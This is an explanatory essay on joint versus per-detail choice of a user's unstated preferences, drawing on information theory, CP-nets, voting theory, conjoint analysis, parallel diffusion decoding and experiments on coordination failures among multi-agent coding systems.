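The value of asking also falls as the assistant gets to know the user. Suppose the three versions of the budget trip now have probabilities of 0.80 for flight and hotel and 0.10 for each of the others. Asking "Which would you give up?" still yields 0.92 bits of information, slightly more than the flight question did in the original example, but it prevents only 0.40 mistakes on average, down from 1.30. If the interruption bothers the user more than 0.40 times as much as one wrong detail, the assistant should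 book the flight and hotel without asking.

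## How far unstated preferences depend on one another

The per-detail rule and the joint rule give the same interpretation when the details are conditionally independent. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends partly on how closely a person's unstated preferences are connected. Voting theorists and market researchers have studied these connections for decades, though not for AI assistants.

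### Dependence in bits

*Total correlation* is the information lost when a joint distribution is replaced by the product of its marginals. For m details,

total correlation = H(y₁) + … + H(yₘ) − H(y₁, …, yₘ)

where H is entropy. On the budget trip, the entropy is 0.904 bits for the flight, 0.915 for the hotel and 0.934 for the third night, which adds up to 2.75 bits. The joint entropy is 1.58 bits, so the total correlation is 1.17 bits. An assistant that treats the extras separately therefore underestimates what the user really wants by a factor of about 2.25 (2 to the power 1.17) on average.

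If the total correlation is zero, the rules agree. A high value doesn't mean that they disagree, though:

| What the user might want | Total correlation (bits) | Per-detail choice | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget trip | 1.17 | All three extras | Flight and hotel |
| All three extras (60%) or none (40%) | 1.94 | All three extras | All three extras |
| Neither of two extras (40%), only the first (30%) or both (30%) | 0.28 | Only the first | Neither |

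In the second row, the extras depend on one another as much as possible, but the rules still give the same answer because one interpretation has a probability above one half.

A very low total correlation limits how far the per-detail rule's all-correct rate can fall below the joint rule's. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap is at most about 1.18 × √(total correlation in bits), which is 12 percentage points at 0.01 bits.

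Checking the details two at a time can make them look more independent than they are. Suppose there are ten extras, the budget covers any nine, and the user is equally likely to give up any one. The correlation between any two extras is only −0.11, which is easy to overlook in a small sample. But the total correlation among all ten is 1.37 bits, higher than for the original trip.

### Links across users and links within one request

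Suppose half of a travel company's bookings are for work. Work travellers want a flexible ticket and a central hotel with probability 0.9 each, and for leisure travellers both probabilities are 0.1. Within each group, the two preferences are independent. Across all bookings, 41% of travellers want both, 41% want neither and 18% want exactly one, so the total correlation is 0.32 bits. Once the assistant learns that this trip is for work, the total correlation falls to zero. If the employer also limited the combined cost of the ticket and hotel, some dependence would remain.

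Two preferences can also be independent across all users but dependent within each group. Suppose half of the users want a direct flight or a central hotel, but not both, because they pay for themselves. The other half travel either in comfort or as cheaply as possible, so they want both or neither. If the two options within each group are equally likely, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of all bookings, and the total correlation is zero. Within each group it is one bit, because either choice determines the other. This example adapts the matching-labels example from Dembczyński and colleagues to travel.

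A pattern across users can still help an assistant learn from little data. But Dembczynski, Waegeman and colleagues (2010) warn in *On Label Dependence in Multi-Label Classification* that pulling individual predictions towards an average pattern may prevent a method from finding the best answer for a particular case.

An assistant never sees the same person make the same request many times in the same circumstances, so it has to look for conditional dependence in its mistakes rather than by counting. Dembczyński and colleagues divide each label into a part that the available information predicts and an error, and they prove that labels are conditionally dependent exactly when their errors are. Suppose an assistant's marginal probability of being right is 90% for each of two details. If the errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. If a single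 misjudgement causes both errors, it gets both right 90% of the time and both wrong 10% of the time.

A developer can therefore check whether an assistant's mistakes on different details tend to occur together. The check should cover each group of similar users separately, since opposite patterns between groups can cancel out, as they do for the flight and hotel above. Mistakes may also occur together only because the assistant overlooked a clue, such as a work email address, and using that clue would then remove the dependence.

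### Where the links come from

Some links between preferences come from hard constraints. A budget limits the total, a part has to fit the machine, and a museum visit has to fall within opening hours. The user may value each extra for its own sake and still have to give one up. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) used a mathematical model to show that concern about the total cost of several proposals can, by itself, make a voter's preference on one proposal depend on the results of the others.

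Other links come from a **hidden purpose**. On the work trip, the ticket and the hotel don't affect each other, but the reason for the trip affects both. These links are the easiest to remove, because learning one fact about the request may be enough. CAPE, the question-asking method that learns from other users' profiles, likewise treats preferences as independent once a hidden variable is known. On the budget trip, though, the hidden variable would have to identify the pair of extras, so learning its value would mean learning the whole answer.

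The third source is **taste**, which can make one choice better or worse depending on another. *Feature Complementarity and Assortment Choice* (2005) compares a toothpaste brand that offers different flavours with one that offers different functions. A single toothpaste can usefully prevent cavities and whiten teeth, but few people would want one that tastes of both cinnamon and banana. This dependence remains even when the assistant knows why the user is buying toothpaste, unlike a dependence that comes from a hidden purpose.

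### Preferences that depend on other choices

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to record preferences that depend on one another. A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a diagram with an arrow from one detail to another if the choice of the first affects what the user prefers for the second. Each detail has a table that ranks its possible values for every combination of values of the details pointing to it. The rankings hold "all else being equal", so they compare outcomes that differ only in that detail.

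In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements are enough to rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. The choice of soup takes priority, because fish soup with its less preferred wine still ranks above vegetable soup with its preferred wine.

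The assistant can find the best outcome by starting with the details that have no arrows pointing to them and giving each its preferred value. It then follows the arrows, choosing the best value for each detail given the choices already made. Boutilier and colleagues show that this always finds the best outcome if the arrows don't form a loop, and that it takes only one step per detail. But the tables can become large, because a detail that depends on five yes-or-no choices needs 32 rankings.

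The same procedure works when something is unavailable. In another example, a user prefers a black jacket and black trousers. The user wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, because a white one would look too colourless, and a white shirt if they don't. If both black items are available, the shirt should be red. If only white trousers are in stock, the assistant should keep the black jacket but change the shirt to white. If it replaced only the trousers, the user would find the outfit too flashy.

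A CP-net describes a user's preferences but not the assistant's uncertainty about them. If the assistant knows every ranking, the total correlation is zero even though the tastes depend on one another. But once the assistant is uncertain about one choice, these tastes make the probabilities of the choices depend on one another too. Suppose a different diner wants fish soup and white wine with probability 0.4, vegetable soup and red wine with probability 0.3, and tomato soup and red wine with probability 0.3. Using the per-detail rule, the assistant chooses fish soup (0.4) and red wine (0.6), a pair the diner never wants.

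CP-nets are much less useful for budgets. If money were no object, the user on the budget trip would want each extra whether or not they got the other two. The CP-net therefore has no arrows, and following it leads to choosing all three extras. Boutilier and colleagues point out that when constraints rule out the best combination, you can't tell from separate rankings which preference the user would give up. The assistant needs to know how much each extra matters to the user, or ask.

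Another difficulty arises when the user cares only that two choices match. Someone may not mind whether the hotel is by the beach or in the old town, as long as the restaurant is nearby. If the assistant records that the user is equally happy with either hotel, and that the best restaurant depends on the hotel, the CP-net contradicts itself, because it implies that a beach hotel with a beach restaurant is better than itself. One solution is to treat the hotel and restaurant as a single detail with four possible values.

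### Answering one question at a time

Political scientists call a voter's preferences *nonseparable* if the preferred result on one issue depends on the results of others. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, describes a voter who supports both longer prison sentences and more prisons, but opposes longer sentences if the state doesn't build the prisons, because existing prisons are already overcrowded. Another voter wants one of two bond issues to pass but considers passing both the worst outcome, because the extra debt could hurt the state's credit rating. Neither voter can express these preferences by voting yes or no on each proposal separately.

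Brams and colleagues call a voter's preferences independent if the voter would want the same result on each proposal whatever happened to the others. With two proposals, eight of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes are independent. With three, only 384 of 40,320 are, or just under 1%. The count gives equal weight to every ranking, including many that no one is likely to hold, so it doesn't mean that 99% of people have dependent preferences. But it does show that independence is a strong assumption, and that it gets stronger with each added detail.

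Lacy (2001), in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses*, ran two survey experiments in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions. Nonseparable preferences explained the changes, while respondents' political knowledge, party loyalty and ideology did not. An assistant that asks about linked details one by one could get inconsistent answers from a user for the same reason. It can reduce the problem by mentioning the other choice in the question, for example "If the flight has a stop, would you still want the central hotel?"

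*Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2012) examines this problem for voters. When issues are complements or substitutes, the best vote on one issue depends on how the others turn out, which the voter doesn't yet know. A user who must accept or reject a direct flight before seeing the hotel is in much the same position.

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when issues are decided separately, the winning combination can be every voter's last choice. The trip with all three extras is a similar case if failing to book anything is the worst outcome, because the booking fails whichever two extras the user wants. Voting on the issues in sequence, with each result announced before the next vote, prevents every voter's last choice from winning. A greedy classifier chain offers similar protection by taking earlier choices into account. Xia, in *Strategic Sequential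 Voting*, describes voting in sequence as only a partial solution to the paradoxes of separate votes.

### Evidence from market research

*Conjoint analysis* is a group of methods for estimating how much each feature contributes to a product's value, based on people's judgements of whole products. Participants rate, rank or choose between profiles, such as apartments described by rent and location. The usual model is additive, so a product's value is the sum of the values of its features. Researchers can also include *interactions*, which add or subtract value when particular features appear together.

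Researchers can test whether interactions matter by fitting both kinds of model to the same judgements and comparing their predictions. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) describe a study in which Elrod, Louviere and Davey did this with students' evaluations of apartments that varied in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety.

The additive model usually does well in such comparisons. Green and Srinivasan's 1990 review, *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, reports that adding interactions often makes predictions worse. Sawtooth Software, which sells programs for conjoint analysis, states that the separate effects of features tend to capture the "vast majority" of the variance in choices, and that most studies need no interactions if they estimate each person's preferences individually. Pooling different people can make features appear to interact when they don't, just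 as pooling work and leisure trips links the choice of ticket to the choice of hotel.

Worse predictions don't prove that interactions are absent, though. Green and Srinivasan give a formula for a model's expected prediction error, as a share of the total variance:

expected error = (R_g² − R²) + (1 − R_g²) × (1 + k/n)

Here R² is the share of variance the model explains, adjusted for its number of parameters, and R_g² is the same share for the most general model under consideration. The model has k parameters, estimated from n profiles. The first term is the loss from leaving something out, and the second grows with the number of parameters.

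Suppose a participant rates 16 profiles with four yes-or-no features. An additive model has five parameters, and adding an interaction for each pair of features raises that to 11. If the larger model explains 80% of the variance, the six extra parameters increase the expected error by 0.20 × 6/16 = 7.5% of the variance. The interactions must therefore explain at least that much to improve the predictions. With 160 profiles, the threshold would be 0.75%.

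Commercial studies at the time had even less data for their size. The average one used 16 profiles to study eight features with three levels each. An additive model with a separate value for each level needs 17 parameters, and including the interactions between every pair of features would add another 112. *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* shows mathematically that a simpler model often predicts better even when the more complex one is true. This supports using a simple model when an assistant has seen only a few of a user's choices, but it doesn't show that the user's preferences are independent.

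Interactions also matter more for some products than others. Green and Srinivasan name food, drinks, personal care products, styling and appearance as areas where they may be important. *An Interaction Model of Consumer Utility* (Green and Devita, 1976) added interactions between pairs of items to an additive model and applied it to people's menu preferences. *Menu-choice modeling with interactions and heterogeneous correlated preferences* (Kamakura and Kwak, 2020) studied menus with dozens of items, such as those of restaurants and internet vendors. Its model represents interactions between items separately from correlations between customers' tastes.

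Most importantly, conjoint studies mainly test for dependence that comes from taste. Even if a user on the budget trip had additive tastes, with each extra worth a fixed amount, the budget alone would create 1.17 bits of total correlation. Small interactions in a conjoint study are therefore weak evidence that the details of a real request are independent.

### When a good average fit hides a failure

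A model can fit well on average and still be wrong about the few combinations that fail outright. Suppose a trip has ten possible extras and the budget covers any nine but not all ten. Each extra adds one point of value, but a trip with all ten is worth nothing because the assistant can't book it. An additive model, which gives each extra a fixed value and sums them, explains 96% of the variance when fitted to all 1,024 possible trips. Yet it predicts the highest value for the trip with all ten extras.

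Common research practices make such failures harder to detect. Green and Srinivasan report that the most common industry designs leave out or severely limit the measurement of interactions. Sawtooth Software's *Modeling Interaction Effects with CVA* notes that researchers can usually choose a study's features so that interactions don't cause severe problems. An assistant can't do this, because the user's request determines which details are open.

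Researchers also often delete completely unrealistic profiles before showing the rest to participants. In the example with ten extras, that would remove the one trip that can't be booked. The additive model would then fit the other 1,023 trips perfectly but still predict that the missing one was the best.

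## What happens when parts are filled in without sight of each other

Links between preferences do no harm if an assistant takes its other choices into account when making each one. Whether it can do this depends partly on how the system produces its output, a method the developer may have chosen for speed or cost. A model that writes its answer in order can base each choice on the earlier ones, but a model that fills in several blanks at once can't, and agents working on separate parts of a task often can't either.

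### Writing in order

Most language models write one token after another, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it (Ringel, Ali and Romano, 2026, *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*). Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, as in a classifier chain.

If an assistant planning the budget trip has already written "direct flight, central hotel", it can take both into account when it decides on the third night. If its probabilities are right and it samples each token from them, it will produce each affordable pair of extras exactly as often as users like this one want that pair, and it will never produce all three. Its choice will be completely right 33% of the time, just below the joint rule's 35%.

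An assistant that drew each extra at random, independently of the others, would do much worse. With the same marginal probabilities, it would include all three extras 30% of the time and one or none 26% of the time. It would produce a coherent trip only 44% of the time.

Writing in order has its own weakness because early choices shape all later ones. Suppose an assistant buys a direct flight before looking up hotel prices, then finds that no central hotel fits the remaining budget. It adds a third night at a cheap hotel instead. The trip is coherent but wrong for a user who would have given up the direct flight to stay in the centre. The mistake is hard to notice because every later choice fits the flight. The models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* similarly kept relying on their early assumptions. An assistant can reduce the risk by drafting several complete plans before it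 buys anything.

A model may also fail to use the other choices even when it has access to them. The third night has a probability of zero once the flight and the hotel are chosen, but the model can account for this only if it adds up the prices.

Google's Gemini made a well-known mistake of this kind in February 2024, when it produced pictures of historical groups, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, with an implausible mix of ethnicities. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Variety is a reasonable default for a picture of someone walking a dog, but the request for soldiers specified a period and a country, which should have overridden that default.

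### Filling several blanks at once

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill it in over several steps, usually completing more than one blank per step. This makes them fast, but the model chooses the tokens for those blanks independently of one another.

*How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two blanks that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with a probability of one half. The first blank is equally likely to be "New" or "Los", and the second is equally likely to be "York" or "Angeles". If the model fills both at once, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. Its prediction for each blank is correct, but it has lost one bit of information, the total correlation between the two words. If it filled in "New" first and then used that word to predict the second,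 "York" would be the only option.

Picking the most probable word for each blank, instead of drawing at random, would not always help, because it applies the per-detail rule to words. If "San Francisco" and "San Diego" are each slightly less probable than "New York", then "San" is the most probable first word and "York" the most probable second word, so the model writes "San York".

Asadov and colleagues also measured how much information real models lose this way. They used two versions each of Dream-Coder 7B and LLaDA 8B, with text from Wikipedia articles and Python programs. They blanked out four neighbouring tokens and added up the model's uncertainty about each one separately. Then they revealed the four tokens one at a time, in 64 random orders, and recorded how uncertain the model still was at each step. The difference between the two totals estimates the information lost by filling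 all four at once:

| Model | Bits lost, text visible on both sides | Bits lost, everything after the blanks also hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder, base version | 1.70 | 4.90 |
| Dream-Coder, tuned to follow instructions | 0.54 | 2.54 |
| LLaDA, base version | 1.78 | 5.47 |
| LLaDA, tuned to follow instructions | 1.67 | 5.03 |

A loss of 4.90 bits means filling the blanks separately makes the right combination about 30 times less probable, on average, than filling them in turn. The loss grows quickly with the number of blanks. With eight tokens instead of four, it more than tripled for both base versions.

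The figures are rough. On ordinary prose, and whenever the later text was hidden, the estimate was typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits too low for the base models. For the instruction-tuned Dream-Coder on prose, the estimate is invalid because the model's predictions contradict one another when the tokens appear in a different order. The table does show that a model can capture a dependence and still lose it through the way it fills in the answer. It doesn't show how closely a hotel and a flight depend on each other, because neighbouring tokens are often parts of one name or phrase and so are unusually dependent.

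A model can't measure this loss from its separate predictions alone. Suppose a user is equally likely to want or not want each of four extras. Filling them in separately loses nothing if the extras are unrelated, but loses 1.42 bits if the user wants exactly two of the four, even though each extra has a probability of one half in both cases.

In practice, though, the separate predictions give useful warning of the loss. For three of the four models, Asadov and colleagues could use these predictions to estimate the loss to within about one bit, mainly because the loss on real text tends to be about half the maximum that the separate uncertainties allow. Measures that combined the uncertainty of all four blanks also predicted the loss better than measures based only on the least certain blank. If at most one blank is uncertain, nothing can be lost. By the same logic, an assistant that is sure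 of every detail except the hotel can settle the details separately.

### Filling only unrelated blanks together

Developers can let a model fill some blanks together, rather than all at once or one at a time. Ringel and colleagues' method, DEMASK, looks for blanks that have little to do with each other, so that the model can fill those together. Their example of blanks that do depend on each other is the sum "1 + _ = _", where a model that fills both at once might write "1 + 2 = 5".

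DEMASK adds a small predictor to the language model. For each pair of blanks, the predictor estimates how much revealing one would change the probabilities for the other. The decoder, which picks the blanks to fill, starts with the leftmost one. It then considers only blanks where the model is fairly confident, and adds the one that depends least on those already picked. When the total dependence would exceed a limit, it stops, fills the chosen blanks together and starts again with the rest.

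Ringel and colleagues prove that this limit also bounds how much filling blanks together can raise the chance of any given kind of result, such as an impossible combination. If the limit is 0.05, that chance can be at most five percentage points higher than if the model had filled the blanks in turn. The proof assumes that the predictor is accurate and that several blanks together never influence another blank by more than the sum of their separate influences. DEMASK made the Dream-7B model write 1.7 to 2.2 times faster, and it matched or beat the accuracy of other fast methods.

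The second assumption held in Ringel and colleagues' tests, but it can fail. One example is the last digits of two unknown numbers and the last digit of their sum. If every digit is equally likely, knowing one of the three doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing two determines the third. A method that checks only pairs would find no dependence and could fill in all three together, and the digits would then add up correctly only one time in ten. DEMASK's confidence requirement would probably prevent this, because the model would give each possible digit a probability of only 10%.

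PUNT, another method Ringel and colleagues describe, repeatedly splits the blanks into groups to find a set that is approximately independent. It has to run the language model several times per step, while DEMASK runs it only once.

An assistant could treat the details of a request in much the same way. On the budget trip, it would decide on the flight, the hotel and the third night with the others in mind, because the budget links them. It could choose a seat and a breakfast at the same time, since neither is likely to affect the other.

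### Agents that share out the work

Dividing a task among several agents can bring back the per-detail rule without anyone choosing it. Suppose a travel company gives the flight, the hotel and the length of the stay to three agents that can't see each other's work. Each agent correctly predicts that the customer probably wants the extra it is considering. They book all three extras, and the trip goes over budget. Better predictions wouldn't help, since each agent has already made the best choice it can with what it knows.

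Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, warned developers about this in a 2025 post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. His example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A main agent assigns the background to one agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its instructions and, according to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that belongs in a different game. Another agent then has to combine two parts that don't match.

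Part of the problem is that each agent receives only a short description of its own task, so Yan recommended passing on the full record of earlier work. But jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports on a session with Yan, notes that the agents can still choose clashing styles even with the same background information. The request leaves the style open, and neither agent can see what the other has chosen.

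Yan revised his advice on April 22, 2026, in a post called *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. According to Cognition's announcement (2026), he still described parallel agents as making implicit choices about matters such as style. But he now thought that a narrower class of systems worked, which Cognition's blog describes as those "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can advise, but only one changes the code at a time. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists some of these arrangements, including one where a separate agent reviews the code that the first has written, and another where a small, fast model sends difficult questions to a larger one.

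Cognition also sells a version of parallel work, described in *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins*. A main Devin divides a large task, gives each piece to another Devin on its own virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts when the pieces come back. The company's reason is that a single agent loses focus when it handles too much in one session, which is a drawback of keeping everything in one agent's view. Splitting the work has drawbacks too. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and that some teams' agents lost information at every hand-off.

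These are companies' accounts of their own experience. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much damage comes from the division itself.

### Two programmers with opposite habits

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested divided work on 51 programming tasks. Each task asked for a Python class, which is a set of functions that share stored data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote every other function without seeing each other's work and a program joined the halves. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

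To make clashes likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists, which keep items in order, and the other to use dictionaries, which store each item under a key. A function that expects one will usually fail if it receives the other.

The agents worked from four versions of each description. The fullest explained every function, gave examples and named the data structure, with phrases like "add to the job_listings list". The barest contained only the names of the functions and their inputs. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished classes passed:

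| Description the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified, without naming the data structure | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Stripping the description lowered scores by about 33 percentage points in both arrangements, so two agents stayed roughly 30 to 35 points behind at every level of description. The gap also appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and averaged 32 points over three runs. Vague instructions and divided work therefore each lowered scores separately. A good description helped the two agents a great deal, since naming the list settled their most important shared choice in advance, but it did not close the gap.

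The single agent had an unfair advantage because it could also see the code that sets up the shared data. Chacón Sartori tested how much this mattered in a further experiment on 50 tasks. When the agents in both arrangements could see that code, one agent passed 72% of tests and two agents passed 57%, averaged over the four descriptions. Access to the code therefore doesn't explain the remaining gap of about 16 points.

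Chacón Sartori attributes those 16 points to the difficulty of coordinating, but some of the loss may come from the imposed habits. An instruction to use lists can conflict with a class designed around dictionaries even if one agent writes the whole class. The single agent had no such instruction, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Agents without opposite habits might clash less often.

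Another experiment, on 53 tasks, tested whether a third agent could repair the damage. It received two halves that the first two agents had written from the barest description, and had to turn them into a working class:

| What the third agent received along with the halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, plus a list of conflicts between the halves | 52.7% |
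| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description, plus the list of conflicts | 82.3% |

With the full description, the third agent did as well as a single agent that had written the class from the start, which passed 88.3%. The list of conflicts didn't help. Knowing that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary doesn't show which one the class needs.

Chacón Sartori concludes that a full description is enough for recovery. But the third agent could also see the whole class, which the first two could not. Even with the barest description, it passed 53% of tests, close to the 56% that a single agent passed with the same description in the main experiment. With the full description, it may have just rewritten the class. In both cases, one agent made all the choices together and did about as well as its information allowed.

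An assistant can do the equivalent of naming the list by settling the shared choices before dividing the work. If the main agent decides that the trip will have a flight and two hotel nights instead of three, and gives each booking agent a spending limit, the booking agents can work at the same time without exceeding the budget.

### When the agents can talk to each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether letting agents exchange messages solves this problem, using 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but often affected the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time.

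Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The messages did not significantly improve success for any of the five models, although the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. They did reduce how often two agents edited the same lines. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to work from agreement about what to build. In one case, two agents carefully divided the lines of a file but never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

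Agents also ignored what they had been told. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and judged that in 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plans and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were mainly failures to share information. Agents whose first message contained a plan produced conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, though this doesn't prove that planning caused the difference.

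The problem persists in models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now more than a year old. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of agents working for different people who may not know about each other. In its *contradictory* tasks, both requests change the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. A single line of code can do both, but each agent is likely to replace the line with its own version. In *complementary* tasks, the agents write separate pieces that have to connect, such as one that supplies data and another that reads it.

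The table shows how often the final program met both requests when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Costs are relative to one agent doing the same type of task:

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Cost | Complementary tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
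| Two agents at once, best of four ways to exchange messages | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Two agents at once, each told the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Having the agents take turns recovered most of the loss on contradictory tasks and used almost no extra resources. The second agent could see what the first had done, but not its request. Letting the agents exchange messages recovered less of the loss and used more resources. Telling each agent the other's full request brought their results close to a single agent's, which suggests that on their own they often failed to share or use the information that mattered.

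The agents were usually competent at their own parts. In 58% of the contradictory tasks that parallel agents failed, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the code passed them all. Giving the agents those tests in advance raised their success rate only to 38%, while a single agent with the tests reached 98%. An agent can check its own part thoroughly and still not know that it clashes with another. Six other combinations of software and model also did much worse on contradictory tasks when the work was split, falling from an average of 60% for one agent to 19% for two that were unaware of each other.

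Taking turns has its own weakness, because the later agent can undo earlier work. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. When this happened, the final program met both requests only 26% of the time, compared with 55% otherwise. Across both types of task, showing agents the history of edits raised the share of overwritten hand-offs from 15% to 30%. Judging by their records, the agents often appear to have mistaken the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request. An agent needs to know the reason for an earlier choice as well as the choice itself, or it may treat another person's wish as a mistake.

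All these results come from tasks designed to make clashes likely. Mediratta and colleagues discarded any contradictory task that could be solved by combining two correct separate solutions. An agent that decides for itself when to divide a task might divide it in better places.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, both with and without the option to create helpers. With the option, the share of tasks fully solved ranged from 11.9 percentage points lower to 2.3 higher, depending on the agent, and the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens.

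The averages combine kinds of work with very different results. On tasks that required fixing one specific problem in an existing program, Claude Code with Opus 5 fell from 83% to 59% when it could use helpers. On building whole programs from written descriptions, it rose from 58% to 65%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 rose from 35% to 58%. The second kind had only 26 tasks, so these gains amount to two and six extra tasks. Still, gains would be expected if a large program has more parts that can be written separately than a small repair does.

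Mismatched choices don't account for every failure in the study, either. In one task, Kimi Code wrote the shared parts of a program itself and then had 20 helpers write 22 commands. It waited for all of them to finish and ran out of time, so some commands were missing and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

### How often separate parts really clash

The strongest evidence that clashes may be rare comes from real software projects. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) built a benchmark called STALE to find pairs of changes that each work alone but fail together. In their example, one agent speeds up a shop's program by having it keep copies of prices it has already looked up. Another agent, unaware of the copies, adds a way to update many prices at once. The two changes merge without warning, but the program can now quote a price of 100 after the real price has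 dropped to 80.

Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. They had coding agents make each change separately, then tested the two together. In 834 runs, they found only one failure caused by combining the changes.

The researchers first counted more clashes because they tested each change only against its own tests but tested the combination against both sets. If one change broke the other's test on its own, the failure looked like a clash between the two. Almost all the apparent clashes disappeared once they ran the same tests on each change and on the combination.

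Xia and colleagues also built 36 tasks in which a clash was much more likely. A script changed one of 12 real Django functions, for example by renaming it or requiring an extra input, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short message describing the change, 82% of runs succeeded. The message was complete and accurate because the researchers generated it from the finished change. Agents that are still working can't do this for each other.

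One failure in 834 runs is about 0.1%, but neither that figure nor the 97% is an estimate of how often agents clash in everyday work. The 0.1% comes from changes that people had already reviewed and accepted, and Xia and colleagues suggest that developers had made them compatible along the way. The selection also left out pairs whose edits overlapped in the text, where a clash is easiest to see. Those pairs made up about 36% of the candidates in a typical batch.

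The 97% figure comes from tasks designed so that the script always changed something the agent had to use. An agent that didn't know about the change had almost no chance of avoiding the clash. The result shows that capable agents can't work around a change they don't know about, but not how often such changes happen at the same time as work that relies on them.

Xia and colleagues propose studying records of agents working in parallel before anyone reviews or repairs the results. They also note that three or more changes can clash even when every pair works together, like the extras on the budget trip, so tests on pairs may miss some failures.

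Nearly all of this evidence is about software, where tests can reveal a clash between parts and a reviewer often sees the code before anyone relies on it. But if separate agents book a flight and a hotel, the traveller may be the first person to see the two bookings together, after the assistant has paid for both.

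## How to measure whether the choices fit together

A developer wants to find mismatched bookings in testing, before a traveller reports them. The most obvious score, the share of details that are right, often doesn't reveal them.

### Why one score is not enough

On the budget trip, the per-detail rule gets 67% of the details right but never gets all three right. The joint rule gets 57% of the details right, but it gets all three right 35% of the time. Which rule looks better therefore depends on which score is used.

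Two assistants can also tie on one score and differ greatly on the others. The last two rows of this table describe the assistants from the previous section that draw the extras at random, either separately or in order:

| How the assistant chooses | Details right | Everything right | Coherent trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-detail rule | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint rule | 57% | 35% | 100% |
| Draws each extra separately | 56% | 15% | 44% |
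| Draws the extras in order | 56% | 33% | 100% |

The last two assistants tie on the share of correct details because each includes the flight 68% of the time. Each therefore matches the user's wish about the flight about 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), whatever it does about the hotel. We can't tell from this share which extras an assistant tends to book together.

The all-correct rate also can't distinguish an affordable trip that this user didn't want from a trip that nobody could book, because both score zero. The losses between Hamming loss and subset 0/1 loss don't help, because they also depend only on how many details match one user's wishes.

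### Slots and whole records

In a dialogue system, a *dialogue state tracker* keeps a running record of what a user has asked for, such as an Indian restaurant in the centre for two people. Each entry in the record is a slot. Researchers have long scored trackers on *slot accuracy*, the share of slots that are right, and *joint goal accuracy*, the share of turns at which the whole record is right. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) traces both measures to a 2013 paper, and *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) still uses them as its main measures.

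*Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) compared ten trackers on conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants, attractions and taxis. Slot accuracy was between 96.5% and 97.6% for all ten, while joint goal accuracy ranged from 47% to 61%. The tracker with the best joint goal accuracy ranked only sixth on slot accuracy.

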